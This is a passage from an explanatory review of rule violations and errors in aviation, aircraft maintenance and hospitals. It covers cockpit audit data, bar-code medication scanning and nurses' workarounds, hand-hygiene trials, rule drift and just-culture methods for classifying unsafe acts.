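By 2013 the programme had collected more than 20,000 observations at over 70 airlines. *Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports the results that James Klinect, the head of the company, presented that year. Observers saw at least one case of intentional noncompliance on 49% of flights. The programme uses this term for a crew's deliberate departure from standard procedure. Common examples were doing a checklist from memory and leaving out altitude calls. In a more serious case, air traffic control told the crew of a Boeing 777 to keep to 160 knots. The captain told his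 first officer to ignore the instruction so that the aircraft would be stable sooner, and he never told the controllers.

Crews that deliberately departed from procedures were two to three times as likely to make other errors or to mismanage threats. A threat is a difficulty that the crew did not create, such as a thunderstorm or a complicated instruction from air traffic control. The number of unintentional errors rose steeply with the number of deliberate departures:

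| Deliberate departures on the flight | Average unintentional errors |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1 |
| One | 3.9 |
| Two or more | 7.5 |

Errors and violations also rise together in DBQ surveys, where the same person reports both. In the cockpit, observers recorded both, so pilots' habits in filling in forms can't explain why they rise together.

However, an observer who has just seen a crew ignore a checklist may watch more critically for the rest of the flight. Observers also have to guess whether a crew broke a procedure intentionally. Sometimes the crew openly discusses doing so. In other cases the crew repeats an error, such as missing four or five calls in one phase of flight, and the observer records this as a single act of intentional noncompliance. "It's not perfect, but it gets us close," Klinect said.

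That rule could misclassify a crew that is merely forgetful. Forgetful crews also make other errors, so misclassifying them would make the link between violations and errors look stronger. The rule also removes four or five missed calls from the count of unintentional errors, which would make the link look weaker. The net effect is unclear, but it seems unlikely to explain a difference as large as that between 2.1 and 7.5.

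### Do violations cause errors?

A violation can cause an error by removing a safeguard against it. For example, a pilot who does a checklist from memory is more likely to miss an item than one who reads it. If violations often cause errors this way, persuading crews to read the checklist would reduce both, and the two would not need entirely separate remedies.

In one case of this kind from the hangar reports, an engineer disconnected a plug for convenience, against the manual and without recording it. He left a work stand nearby to remind himself to reconnect the plug, but somebody moved the stand, and he remembered only when he got home. He fixed the problem by phoning a colleague. In another case, the error came before the violation. An engineer forgot to fill an engine's oil tank, then skipped the engine test, the last chance to find the error, because he decided there wasn't time before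 departure. The engine was extensively damaged.

The ATSB found evidence that shortcuts tended to combine with errors in the 28% of occurrences that involved two events. The order in which they happened matters, but it can't be determined from the LOSA averages or from Fogarty and Worth's surveys, which measured errors and violations at the same time. Fogarty and Worth drew an arrow from violations to errors in their model because they expected violations to contribute to errors.

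A third factor could also cause both. A crew flying through a storm, for example, might depart from procedures and also make errors. But the difficulty of the flight is probably not the main explanation, because flights had about the same average number of threats however many times the crew departed from procedures. A threat count doesn't capture everything that makes a flight hard, though, and may not show that the crew was tired.

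Crews' attitudes to their airline are a stronger candidate. *The link between safety attitudes and observed performance in flight operations* compared pilots' answers to a questionnaire given during a LOSA with what the observers saw. Crews who thought well of their airline's safety culture committed fewer violations, caught more of their errors and made fewer errors that led to others. The differences were generally a standard deviation or more, so the average crew with a positive view did better than about 84% of crews with a negative view. Morale and job satisfaction showed the same pattern, but more weakly.

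Those differences are very large, and common method bias can't easily explain them because the pilots reported their attitudes and observers recorded their behaviour. They are hard to reconcile with a strict division in which attitudes affect only violations. However, attitudes could affect how a crew handles an error without affecting the lapse of attention or memory that caused it. A crew that takes safety seriously may mishear an instruction as often as any other crew, but be quicker to question it.

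The crews' views may also result from conditions at their airline. Pilots who see colleagues break rules without consequences may correctly conclude that the safety culture is poor, and the same airline may give its pilots worse training. In that case, the airline's management would be the cause of both the pilots' opinions and their worse training.

Violations probably cause some errors, and poor conditions probably cause some errors and some violations. The best way to find out how much each contributes to errors and violations occurring together would be to compare the same pilots on flights with and without a violation, which would hold their skill and attitudes roughly constant. LOSA can't do this because it keeps pilots anonymous, which encourages them to behave normally.

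### Attitudes compared with working conditions

Key and colleagues drew on more than 200 of the 380 sources they found on aviation maintenance and other dangerous work. They report that personality and individual attitudes are less strongly related to noncompliance than safety climate, competing demands and group norms are. An engineer faces competing demands, for example, when a manager expects them to follow every step and also have the aircraft ready by six.

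This finding supports the usual claim that norms and incentives influence violations, but it weakens the claim that attitudes do too, since an engineer's own attitudes seem to matter less. In the driving studies that Somoray and colleagues pooled, attitude was the strongest predictor of intention. Attitudes may matter more on the road because drivers mostly choose their own speed, while engineers work in teams to somebody else's schedule.

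Attitudes may also look like weaker predictors than they are because Key and colleagues count every failure to follow a written procedure as noncompliance, "whether intentionally or not". They estimate that only 16% to 34% of these failures are wilful. Attitudes might predict the wilful failures quite well and still have little relationship with the total, which is mostly errors. Key and colleagues accept, citing Hobbs and Williamson, that errors and violations have different contributing factors, but they do not separate errors from violations when they compare attitudes with working conditions.

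### Remedies in aviation

Airlines have traditionally responded to failures by disciplining or retraining the person responsible, an approach that Key and colleagues call "blame and train". Hobbs describes how it failed at Eastern Airlines. In 1983 two engineers fitted new chip detectors, small magnetic plugs that collect metal particles from the oil, to all three engines of an airliner. The detectors had always come from the foreman's office with their rubber seals attached. That night the office had none, so one engineer took some from the stockroom, and these had no seals. Both engineers assumed the parts were ready to fit. All three engines leaked oil in flight. The crew shut one down during the descent into the Bahamas and turned back towards Miami, and on the way the other two failed. They restarted the first engine at about 4,000 feet and landed safely.

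The airline had already had 12 incidents involving the same seals and detectors in the previous 20 months. Each time, managers blamed the engineers rather than the procedure and responded with discipline and training, but neither stopped the incidents.

The ATSB recommends that maintenance staff avoid, where possible, doing the same task on every engine, or on every copy of another critical system, during one visit. Had Eastern followed this practice, the aircraft would probably have lost one engine instead of three, whatever the engineers' reasons for not fitting the seals.

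Key and colleagues recommend changes at every level, from the individual engineer to the whole organisation. The table lists their main remedies for engineers and crews, the kind of behaviour each seems most likely to affect, and the strength of the evidence.

| Remedy | Likely to affect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Better shift schedules, rest breaks and short naps | Errors | Moderate: incidents are more common on shifts with a high risk of fatigue, and studies support naps for alertness, but the effect on following procedures is an inference |
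| Face-to-face handovers between shifts, with written notes and ideally a checklist | Errors | Fairly good: studies find fewer errors when staff combine speech and paper |
| Reviewing procedures to make them accurate and usable | Both | Moderate: engineers often blame bad procedures for violations, but this doesn't show how far better ones would reduce them |
| Setting clear limits and correcting deviations even when work is going smoothly | Violations | Weak: it rests mainly on accounts of how shortcuts gradually become normal |
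| Using checklists consistently, and stopping when attention is low | Errors | Weak: it comes largely from official safety guidance |
| Training in teamwork and communication | Both | Uncertain: Key and colleagues call for more research on whether it works in maintenance |
| Support for stress and well-being | Errors | Indirect: stress and health are related to safety, but the benefit of wellness programmes is a prediction |

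The best-supported remedies in the table are mostly for errors. The evidence for the remedies for violations consists largely of arguments that they should work.

Continental Airlines audited its cockpits in 1996, made changes throughout the company and trained every pilot in managing errors. Klinect and colleagues report that a second audit in 2000 found better use of checklists and 70% fewer approaches that failed to meet the airline's criteria for a stable descent. The figures come from the airline's own manager of human factors training. There was no comparison group, so other changes over those four years may have helped. The figures also don't show whether errors, violations or both declined, because an unstable approach can result from poor flying or from a crew's decision to carry on when the rules require them to abandon the landing.

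## Evidence from hospitals

Hospital staff, like aircraft engineers, follow written procedures under time pressure. Researchers have watched staff give thousands of doses of medicine and randomly assigned wards to different hand-washing campaigns. These studies measure behaviour more directly than most driving trials do, although many of the failures they count could be either errors or violations.

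### Why anaesthetists depart from guidelines

Beatty and Beatty (2004), in *Anaesthetists' intentions to violate safety guidelines*, applied the theory of planned behaviour to three violations: failing to visit patients before surgery, failing to check equipment before an anaesthetic, and silencing alarms during the anaesthetic. The list came from discussions with the Medical Defence Union, which defends British doctors against legal claims.

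Anaesthetists' intentions depended most on what they thought their peers would say, then on their own sense of right and wrong, then on the consequences they expected, and last on how much control they thought they had. In the pooled driving studies, attitude mattered most. Norms may matter more to anaesthetists because, like aircraft engineers, they work in teams with people whose respect they need.

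Anaesthetists who thought the guidelines mattered were less likely to intend to break them, except when it came to silencing alarms. Beatty and Beatty suggest that anaesthetists may not trust the alarms. If most alarms are false, silencing them is reasonable, and more reliable alarms would probably do more good than a campaign about professional standards.

The study measured only intentions, which only weakly predict behaviour on the road. It did not cover errors, so it can't show that peer opinion has no effect on them.

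For *Identifying violation-provoking conditions in a healthcare setting* (2008), Phipps and colleagues observed and interviewed 23 consultant anaesthetists. They concluded that violations depend on the nature of the rule, the situation, and the anaesthetist, both as an individual and as a member of a profession. A study of this kind can identify these influences but can't measure how much each one matters. It is still a useful check on Beatty and Beatty's questionnaire, because questions about a person's beliefs are unlikely to reveal a problem with the rule itself.

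Surveys also suggest that the situation matters. *Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science* describes a study in which staff at two highly regarded children's hospitals reported their own violations when giving medicines. They reported more violations in emergencies than in routine work. Violations also varied by type of ward, but levels were similar at the two hospitals. In *Perioperative patient safety management activities*, a survey of 330 operating-room nurses at 12 Korean hospitals, Kim and Jeong (2021) found that nurses who rated their hospital's safety management more highly also had better attitudes to safety, stronger norms and a greater sense of control. All the answers came from one questionnaire, so common method bias could explain part of the link. But if the link is real, managers can influence attitudes by changing how the hospital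 runs.

### Bar codes as a remedy for errors

Many hospitals now use bar codes to prevent medication errors. At the bedside, the nurse scans the bar codes on the patient's wristband and on each dose's packet, and a computer compares them with an electronic record of the doctor's orders. If the patient, drug, dose or time doesn't match, the computer warns the nurse. A nurse who picks up the wrong one of two similar packets can therefore find out before giving it to the patient.

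Poon and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration*, tested a bar-code system at an American teaching hospital. Observers watched nurses give 14,041 doses on units that had the system and units that did not yet have it. The researchers also checked 3,082 transcriptions, in which staff copy a doctor's order into the record of medicines to give. Two clinicians then judged which errors could have harmed a patient.

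| | Without bar codes | With bar codes |
|---|---|---|
| Doses with an error other than bad timing | 11.5% | 6.8% |
| Doses with a potentially harmful error other than bad timing | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Transcriptions with an error | 6.1% | 0% |

Doses given too early or too late also fell, by 27%, but the number of potentially harmful timing errors did not change significantly.

These reductions are too large to be due to chance. The units did not get the system at random, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed, but it is hard to think of one that would halve the potentially harmful errors. The system also seems to have worked without making anyone more skilful or motivated, as the theory predicts for a remedy aimed at slips and lapses.

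Transcription errors probably disappeared because orders reached the record electronically and nobody had to copy them out. Scanning, however, protects the patient only if the nurse does it. It adds a step to the job and a rule requiring the nurse to do it.

### How nurses get round the scanner

A workaround is an unofficial way of doing a task that bypasses a prescribed step. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied barcode scanning of medication at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They observed and shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and analysed a month of computer logs from four of the hospitals. They identified 15 types of workaround.

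Some nurses worked around the scanning system by sticking copies of patients' wristbands on doorjambs, supply cupboards and the scanners themselves, or by wearing several on their sleeves. This let them scan a patient's code without going to the bedside, but made it easy to scan the wrong patient's. Other nurses carried several patients' scanned medicines on one cart, or scanned one tablet twice instead of scanning two tablets that looked the same. Some turned off the alarm sounds to avoid disturbing patients.

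Koppel and colleagues found 31 probable causes of the workarounds, most of them practical. Batteries died, carts did not fit through doors, and wireless connections dropped out. Patients chewed their wristbands or soaked them. On some packets, a label reminding nurses to scan the bar code covered the bar code. Most workarounds had several causes. Giving a medicine without scanning it, for example, could result from 19 of the 31.

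The logs covered 307,698 doses. Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of them, recording the dose without a confirming scan, and the system prompted them for a reason. In 77% of these overrides, the reason was a failed scan, with no indication of whether the bar code or the equipment was at fault. In another 16%, the medicine had no readable bar code. Nurses also overrode the check on the patient's identity 4.2% of the time, and 60% of those overrides involved a missing or unreadable wristband. Only four overrides of either kind had an explanation from the nurse suggesting that scanning was unnecessary.

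Nurses wrote these explanations themselves, and a nurse who skipped a scan to avoid the effort is unlikely to have said so. The 10.3% figure also can't be read as a violation rate, because the system allows an override when a code won't scan, so many overrides were legitimate. It also misses one of the most dangerous workarounds, scanning a spare wristband on a doorjamb, which the logs record as a perfect check.

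Some of the 15 types are not clearly violations either. Koppel and colleagues include steps that staff missed because they had too little training or did not know the hospital's policy. Those are mistakes or lapses, since staff cannot deliberately break a rule they do not know.

Even so, the research shows how a remedy for errors can create new violations. Buying scanners gave the hospital a new rule about scanning wristbands, which nurses could break. When a nurse breaks that rule, the error that the scanner was meant to prevent can happen again.

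The fall in the error rate from 11.5% to 6.8% that Poon and colleagues found already includes the effect of any workarounds on those units, because their observers counted the errors that still occurred with the system in use. Fewer workarounds might have made the fall larger, but the difference can't be calculated from the published error rates. Koppel and colleagues also think the scanners are valuable. In one year at four of their hospitals, nurses changed what they were doing after 23,828 mismatch warnings, or nearly four for every 1,000 scans.

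Koppel and colleagues mainly recommend fixing the obstacles, because repeating the rules or adding new ones may not reduce workarounds. They argue that following the policy should nearly always be easier than getting round it. Where that isn't possible, they recommend explaining the safety reasons and coaching staff instead of punishing them. Changes to equipment and hospital policy reduced several workarounds during the study, though they give no figures. The problem has persisted, and Outpatient Surgery's *Ideas That Work* (2024) reports that ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, included bar-code workarounds in its top ten safety concerns for 2024.

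### Two signs about hand washing

Hospital staff generally know that they should clean their hands before and after touching a patient, but they often don't. Luangasanatip, Hongsuwan and colleagues (2015), in *Comparative efficacy of interventions to promote hand hygiene in hospital*, cite a World Health Organization (WHO) review in which staff cleaned their hands, on average, 38.7% of the times they should have. The figure ranged from 5% to 89% across studies.

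Hospital staff sometimes fail to wash their hands because of an error rather than a violation. An infection control specialist writes in Infection Control Today (2026) of having assumed for years that colleagues meant to break the rules. The specialist now thinks that colleagues forget, have something more urgent to do, or work somewhere that makes hand washing difficult. Forgetting is a lapse, while skipping hand washing to reach a patient who is falling out of bed is a situational violation.

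Grant and Hofmann (2011, *It's Not All About Me*) ran two experiments at an American hospital that help separate forgetting from a lack of motivation. They put signs above soap and gel dispensers. One sign read "Hand hygiene prevents you from catching diseases", another had "patients" in place of "you", and a third had the managers' slogan, "Gel in, wash out".

In the first experiment, Grant and Hofmann assigned the three signs at random to 66 dispensers. Cleaning staff weighed the bags of soap and gel to measure how much people used in the two weeks before and the two weeks after the signs went up. Nine months later, the researchers repeated the comparison on eight other units, grouped into four similar pairs. One unit in each pair got the "you" sign and the other the "patients" sign. Nurses trained as observers secretly recorded whether staff cleaned their hands before and after touching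 patients.

| Sign | Share of soap or gel used, before and after | Occasions when staff cleaned their hands, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| "Patients" | 37% to 54% | 81% to 89% |
| "You" | 35% to 34% | 80% to 80% |
| Managers' slogan | 38% to 40% | Not tested |

All three signs could remind someone who had forgotten, so they should have worked about equally well if forgetting were the main problem. Only the sign about patients made a clear difference, which suggests that many failures to wash hands had to do with motivation. Grant and Hofmann argue that staff think they are unlikely to catch anything themselves, because they often don't wash their hands and rarely fall ill as a result, but see patients as vulnerable.

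The first experiment is the stronger of the two. Someone may have read the sign at one dispenser and used another, but that would tend to hide a difference between the signs. Patients and visitors may also have used the dispensers.

In the second experiment, the rise from 81% to 89% was statistically significant and the change under the "you" sign was not, but that doesn't establish that the signs had different effects. Observers recorded only 69 opportunities under the "you" sign after it went up, and a gap this large between the two changes would arise by chance more than one time in ten if the signs worked equally well. The doctors' results also complicate the comparison, because their rate rose with both signs, from 72% to 93% with the "patients" sign and from 73% to 88% with the "you" sign. However, the observers recorded only 16 to 29 opportunities for doctors in each period.

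Both experiments lasted two weeks after the signs went up. Grant and Hofmann acknowledge that the effects of hand hygiene campaigns often fade, and suggest changing the message from time to time.

### Education compared with goals and rewards

Hospitals more often combine several remedies. The WHO's 2005 campaign, known as WHO-5, had five parts: making soap and gel available, training staff, giving them feedback on how often they cleaned their hands, posting reminders, and having managers visibly treat hand hygiene as a priority. Some hospitals have also set goals, offered rewards, or held individuals or whole units accountable.

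Luangasanatip and colleagues screened 3,639 studies of these remedies and kept the 41 that met basic quality standards. Six were randomised trials. Most of the others measured hand hygiene several times before and after a campaign, which makes it possible to separate the campaign's effect from a trend that had already begun.

Few studies compared one campaign directly with another, so the reviewers used network meta-analysis, which can compare two campaigns through a shared alternative. For example, if some studies compare WHO-5 with doing nothing, and others compare an extended version with doing nothing, their combined results give an estimate of how the two versions compare.

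They measured the effects as odds ratios. The odds of cleaning hands are the share of occasions when staff do it divided by the share when they don't:

odds = p / (1 - p)

At the WHO's average of 38.7%, the odds of staff cleaning their hands are 0.387 / 0.613, or about 0.63. An odds ratio of 6.51 raises them to about 4.1, which means staff clean their hands 80% of the time. The table applies each strategy's estimate to the same starting point. According to the model, each range has a 95% probability of containing the true effect.

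| Strategy | Odds ratio compared with doing nothing (range) | Hand cleaning, starting from 38.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Education or better facilities alone | 4.30 (0.43 to 46.57) | 73% |
| WHO-5 | 6.51 (1.58 to 31.91) | 80% |
| WHO-5 with goals, rewards or accountability | 11.83 (2.67 to 53.79) | 88% |

The theory would predict this order if most failures to clean hands were violations. But the ranges are very wide. Compared with WHO-5, the extended version has an odds ratio of 1.82 (11.83 divided by 6.51), with a range of 0.2 to 12.2, so the additions might help a great deal, do nothing or even make things worse. The first row also includes studies that only improved the facilities, so it doesn't test education alone.

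The randomised trials are better evidence that setting goals helps. Huis and colleagues randomised 67 wards at three Dutch hospitals. Hand cleaning rose from 23% to 42% on wards with most of the WHO-5 measures, and from 20% to 53% on wards that also set goals and worked with managers and role models. Both improvements lasted at least six months. The comparison wards had already received education and reminders, so the extra gain must have come from something else. The theory recommends remedies like goals and role models for violations.

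Fuller and colleagues tested goal setting on 60 British wards and found more mixed results. Hand cleaning rose by 7 to 9 percentage points in intensive care but did not improve on wards for elderly patients, where only half the wards carried out the programme. Pooling the two trials gives an odds ratio of 1.35 (range 1.04 to 1.76), which would raise a rate of 42% to about 49%. This gain is much smaller than the network analysis implies, but the evidence for it is firmer.

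There is less evidence on the other additions. When Talbot and colleagues added accountability to a programme that already had goals and rewards, hand cleaning was on average 15 percentage points higher than expected from the earlier trend, but the study had no randomised comparison group. In a randomised trial by Salamati and colleagues, all the nursing staff received education and some also had motivational interviewing, a style of counselling developed to help people with alcoholism change their behaviour. Hand hygiene scores improved in the group that had the interviews, but it isn't clear how the researchers calculated them.

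One randomised trial fits the theory less well. Nurses in China who received an education programme, with no goals or rewards, improved their rate of hand cleaning by 33 percentage points before contact with patients and 20 points after it, compared with nurses who received nothing. Their rates had started at about 25% and 37%. Perhaps they had not known all the occasions when they were supposed to clean their hands, in which case many of their failures were mistakes and education was the right remedy. Or the course may have persuaded them that hand cleaning mattered, since it is hard to teach people about infection without giving them a reason to prevent it. Gould and colleagues tested a series of lectures in surgical intensive care, without randomisation, and detected no difference.

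Other reviewers have been more cautious. In a systematic review summarised by Nursing Review, they considered the studies too varied to combine and concluded that campaigns with some but not all of the WHO's measures may slightly improve hand hygiene.

### How practice drifts away from the rule

Even a successful campaign may not have a lasting effect. In *Violations and migrations in health care* (2006), Amalberti, Vincent and colleagues propose a general explanation for why people gradually stop following safety rules. It builds on the work of Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher who argued that workers tend to follow the most productive path rather than the strictest procedure.

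According to this account, a new rule limits staff to a safe range of actions, with a margin between that limit and the point where someone gets hurt. Then managers, often the same ones who introduced the rule, ask for more work in the same time. Staff find they can save time by going slightly over the limit. Nothing bad happens, because the margin is wide, and staff also like shortcuts that get them home earlier. Colleagues copy the shortcut and managers tolerate it, so it becomes the normal way to work. Staff may later return to the rule, or they may take bigger shortcuts until a patient is harmed.

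A rule at a French military hospital followed much of this course. In 2004 the chief anaesthetist asked colleagues to record, the day before each operation, which drugs they planned to use and how they would keep the patient's airway open. Before the rule, the files contained an average of 62% of this information. Two weeks after the rule was introduced, they contained 78%, and at six months the figure had barely fallen. By 12 months it had dropped almost to its original level. The anaesthetists did not know that anyone was checking, and nobody had reminded them of the rule.

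Their reasons were mostly about competing work. On Sundays a single anaesthetist had to see all of Monday's patients and deal with emergencies, and by the end of the year the records for Monday's operations were less complete than those for other days. A senior doctor who had followed the rule at first stopped doing so, and the others may have taken that as permission. This fits Beatty and Beatty's finding that anaesthetists care most about what their peers think. However, a busy doctor is also more likely to forget to write something down, and forgetting leaves the same gap in a file as a deliberate omission. None of the adverse events during the study was related to the rule, so the doctors who thought it unimportant may have been right.

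Amalberti and colleagues argue that hospitals can't abolish violations and should manage them instead. They point out that a violation requires a rule, so a high number of violations may mean that a system has many safeguards. A hospital that adds 20 rules will probably record more violations than one that adds none, even if its patients are safer. Drift away from the rules is also partly how staff adapt to conditions that have changed since the rules were written.

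They recommend relaxing some constraints, getting colleagues to monitor one another, and restraining the few individuals who are dangerous, in a combination that depends on how far practice has drifted. If a rule takes a lot of time and protects nobody, it is sensible to drop it. If most of a team has drifted, disciplining one member is unlikely to change what the others regard as normal.

The argument is persuasive for rules that matter little, but riskier to accept where the safety margin is small. Staff judge a shortcut by what has happened so far, so one that kills one patient in 10,000 will look safe to nearly everyone who takes it. The account is also hard to test, because it is compatible with practice drifting further from the rule, staying where it is or returning to the rule.

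Hand hygiene campaigns provide some evidence that drift isn't inevitable. Luangasanatip and colleagues found two studies that followed a campaign for at least two years, and hand cleaning did not decline in either. Both campaigns used feedback, goals and rewards, whereas the French anaesthetists got no feedback. Two campaigns are too few to show that feedback made the difference, especially as hospitals may be more likely to publish results when improvements last.

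Drift can also spread from one rule to another. Churruca, Ellis and Braithwaite (2018), in *'Broken hospital windows'*, discuss whether visible disorder in a hospital encourages staff to break rules, as some criminologists believe broken windows encourage crime. They present this as an unproven idea that needs research.

### Comparison with the evidence on drivers

Hospital trials provide better evidence than driving trials that poor motivation needs its own remedy. Hazard training and speed cameras were tested in separate studies, whereas the Dutch hand hygiene trial measured the same behaviour on all its wards. The wards had similar education and reminders, and hand hygiene improved more on those that also worked on goals and norms. The sign experiments kept the reminder constant and changed only the reason given for acting.

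Neither kind of study is a full crossed test, because neither measured errors separately from violations. When a ward sets a target, a nurse may become less likely to forget to wash her hands as well as less likely to skip it on purpose. The bar-code study did measure errors with medicines, but it did not test whether a campaign about motivation would also have reduced them.

Research on workarounds gives the least support for separate remedies. Nurses can't scan a wristband that the patient has chewed, however willing they are. Better wristbands, batteries and carts would remove many of the reasons for workarounds and let the scanner catch more errors. Better design is often the best remedy for situational violations like these, and HSE also recommends it for slips and lapses.

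## Acts that are hard to classify

A nurse who gives a medicine without scanning the patient's wristband because it has been chewed has knowingly skipped a required step, but few managers would discipline her for it. Many hospitals, airlines and railways use a fixed list of questions to classify unsafe acts and help decide how to treat the people involved. Classification also matters for research, because if trained people can't agree on which acts are errors and which are violations, studies of the two may not be measuring separate things.

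### The sorting procedure

Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, set out a series of questions for classifying unsafe acts, which many organisations have adapted. The questions are part of what he calls a just culture, in which the response to an unsafe act depends on the kind of act and not on how badly it turned out. An investigator takes each act in an accident separately and goes through the questions in order until one of them classifies it.

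| Question | Answer | Verdict | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the person intend both the act and the harm? | Yes | Sabotage or similar | Severe sanctions, perhaps from a court |
| Had they taken alcohol or unauthorised drugs? | Yes | Substance abuse, less serious if they were treating an illness | Severe sanctions, or careful judgement if they were ill |
| Did they knowingly break a safety procedure? | Yes, and it was available, workable, intelligible and correct | Possible reckless violation | Careful judgement |
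| | Yes, but it was not | System-induced violation | Careful judgement, though the fault lies more with the system |
| Would a similar colleague have done the same? | No, and the person had proper training and experience | Possible negligent error | Careful judgement |
| | No, but their training, selection or experience was deficient | System-induced error | No blame |
| Do they have a history of unsafe acts? | Yes | Blameless error | Training or counselling |
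| | No | Blameless error | No blame |

In the substitution test, which Reason credits to Neil Johnston, the investigator imagines replacing the person with someone of comparable qualifications and experience who sees events as they appeared at the time. Johnston argues that if the replacement would probably have done the same, blame only hides the faults in the system. Reason suggests also asking the person's peers whether they could be sure they would have acted differently.

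The technician whose faulty wiring contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster fails this test, because a properly trained colleague would have wired the signal box differently. But he had largely taught himself, without adequate training or supervision, so Reason classes his act as a system-induced error.

David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, helped bring just culture into American hospitals. In *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"*, Marx (2001) used four labels: human error, negligence, recklessness and intentional rule violation. He accepted that they overlap and that all four can occur in one mishap. In PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), he used three: human error, reckless behaviour and "at-risk behaviour", meaning a shortcut that the person has convinced themselves is right. UMMS (2020), an American hospital group, tells its managers to console staff after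 an error, coach them after at-risk behaviour and consider corrective action after reckless behaviour. Managers must also look for a system failure in every case.

### One case, two verdicts

In one of Marx's examples, a new phlebotomist, a worker who draws blood samples, checks a patient's identity and draws blood on an early morning round. She is required to label the tubes at the bedside, but the bright lights are annoying the patient, so she turns them off and takes the tubes to the nurses' station. While she is labelling them, a nurse puts down an unlabelled tube of someone else's blood. The phlebotomist thinks one of her own tubes has rolled away, and labels the nurse's tube too. The laboratory uses that tube to match blood for her patient, who has a moderately severe reaction to the transfusion.

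Labelling the wrong tube was an error, because she assumed the tube was hers. Taking the tubes to the nurses' station was a violation, because she knew the rule. Under Reason's procedure, the investigator next considers the rule itself. It was available, intelligible and correct, and she could have followed it by leaving the lights on a little longer, so the procedure classes the act as a possible reckless violation. In Reason's view, the violation also makes her error more culpable, because people should realise that breaking a rule makes errors more likely.

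Marx decides that she was not reckless. She had already identified the patient and had only one set of tubes, so she saw no significant risk. In his later scheme this looks like at-risk behaviour, and her manager would coach her. Reason's verdict is only a "possible" one, and he accepts that recklessness in law requires a deliberate and unjustifiable risk, so the two might agree. But the investigator would have to decide how much danger she saw, and the question about the procedure doesn't establish that.

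Marx also asks whether she would have told the same story if she could have been fired for a knowing violation. She might have said that she followed the procedure and did not know how the mix-up happened. The American scheme for pilots who report their own violations creates the same temptation, because it waives the penalty only if the violation was "inadvertent and not deliberate". Incident reports may therefore undercount violations and overcount errors.

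### Breaking a rule without knowing it

On 8 January 2003, an Air Midwest flight crashed shortly after take-off from Charlotte, North Carolina, killing all 21 people aboard. Hobbs describes the maintenance work that contributed to the crash. An engineer was adjusting the cables that control the elevators, the tail surfaces that tilt the nose up or down. The manufacturer required the whole rigging procedure, but the engineer did only the steps that seemed relevant and left the elevators with about half their proper downward travel. One of the skipped steps might have revealed the problem.

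The engineer made a mistake, although an observer with the manual could have taken it for a shortcut. He had never done the job before, and both he and the inspector training him had misunderstood the procedure. Since he did not knowingly break a rule, Reason's next step is the substitution test. The engineer would probably pass, because the inspector misread the procedure in the same way.

Investigators can classify such acts only if they ask what the person believed. The *Decision-making chart* from Traficom, the Finnish transport regulator, includes the question of whether people thought they were following the procedure. Many accident statistics don't record the answer. For example, Key and colleagues cite estimates that failure to follow procedures, deliberate or not, contributes to between 40.5% and 87% of maintenance-related events.

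### Unworkable rules and misjudged risks

Reason's procedure allows for rules that people can't follow, but "workable" is a matter of degree. The British Rail shunters sometimes could not join the wagons at all without breaking their rule. An engineer who has one hour for a two-hour job could follow the manual, but only by delaying the aircraft. Reason would let a "jury" of the person's peers decide. Peers know the work, but they may also be in the habit of breaking the rule.

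Violations by people who misjudge the risk are a bigger problem for the theory that errors and violations need different remedies. Marx reports that over half the maintenance mishaps at one American airline involved a knowing violation of company policy. Most of these violations had become normal over time, and the staff did not know that they were significantly increasing the risk. Their acts were therefore both violations of a rule and mistakes about the danger.

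Some people break a rule deliberately because they underestimate the danger. Explaining the danger might stop them, yet better information is supposed to be a remedy for errors, and breaking a rule deliberately is a violation. The theory of planned behaviour explains the overlap, since correcting someone's belief about the danger also changes their attitude towards breaking the rule.

The airline's figure is also hard to reconcile with Reason's estimate, based on experience, that perhaps 90% or more of unsafe acts are blameless. Reason does not count knowing violations as blameless. The two figures measure different things, and one mishap can include several acts. Even so, an organisation that followed Reason's scheme might have far more cases needing careful judgement than he expected.

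Marx concludes that the local culture decides which violations count as reckless. He says that everyone would condemn a surgeon who walked into an operating theatre without scrubbing, but that the same surgeon may clean their hands only about half the time on the wards without anyone objecting. He also thinks some knowing violations are right, since no set of rules fits every patient.

### Choosing not to know

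Motivated ignorance means avoiding information that would oblige you to act. Suppose a maintenance manager suspects that a batch of bolts is weak. No rule requires him to test them. A test would take an hour, but he doesn't order one because a bad result would force him to ground four aircraft.

The manager has not knowingly broken a rule, so Reason's procedure sends him to the substitution test. If other managers under the same pressure would also have avoided testing the bolts, the procedure classes his act as a blameless error. That seems wrong, because he avoided testing them on purpose. Marx defines negligence as failing to recognise a risk that you should have recognised, and recklessness as consciously disregarding a risk. Neither definition quite fits the manager, who doesn't know that the bolts are weak but knows that they might be and has decided not to find out.

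The usual remedies for errors would probably fail here. Training the manager to recognise weak bolts won't help if he doesn't want to look, and he could have had better information within the hour. Punishment is more likely to work here than with an ordinary lapse. Marx quotes a legal argument that the threat of punishment can't deter negligent people, because they don't realise it applies to them. The American Law Institute replies that the threat gives people a further motive to take care before they act. That reply is stronger for the manager than for a nurse who forgets a dose, because he made a choice that the threat of a penalty might have changed.

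A policy that punishes only knowing violations could make motivated ignorance more common, since it gives people a reason to avoid finding out. A rule that required the test and sent the result to someone other than the manager would remove much of the advantage of not knowing. A manager who then skipped the test would be committing an ordinary violation.

### Judging the act by its outcome

In a just culture, the outcome of an act is not supposed to affect how it is judged. Marx contrasts this with a points system at a hospital in Dallas, which gave nurses five points for using the wrong medicine and another 70 if the patient died. A nurse with more than 55 points could lose her job. A well-meaning nurse who used the wrong medicine could therefore face dismissal if the patient died, while a drunk nurse who harmed nobody might score 10 to 20 points.

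Outcome bias, the tendency to give the result too much weight when judging a decision, can affect people even without such a system. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 anaesthetists, who did not know the purpose of the study, to judge the care.

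The share of "appropriate" ratings for the care fell by 31 percentage points when the injury changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it changed from permanent to temporary. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

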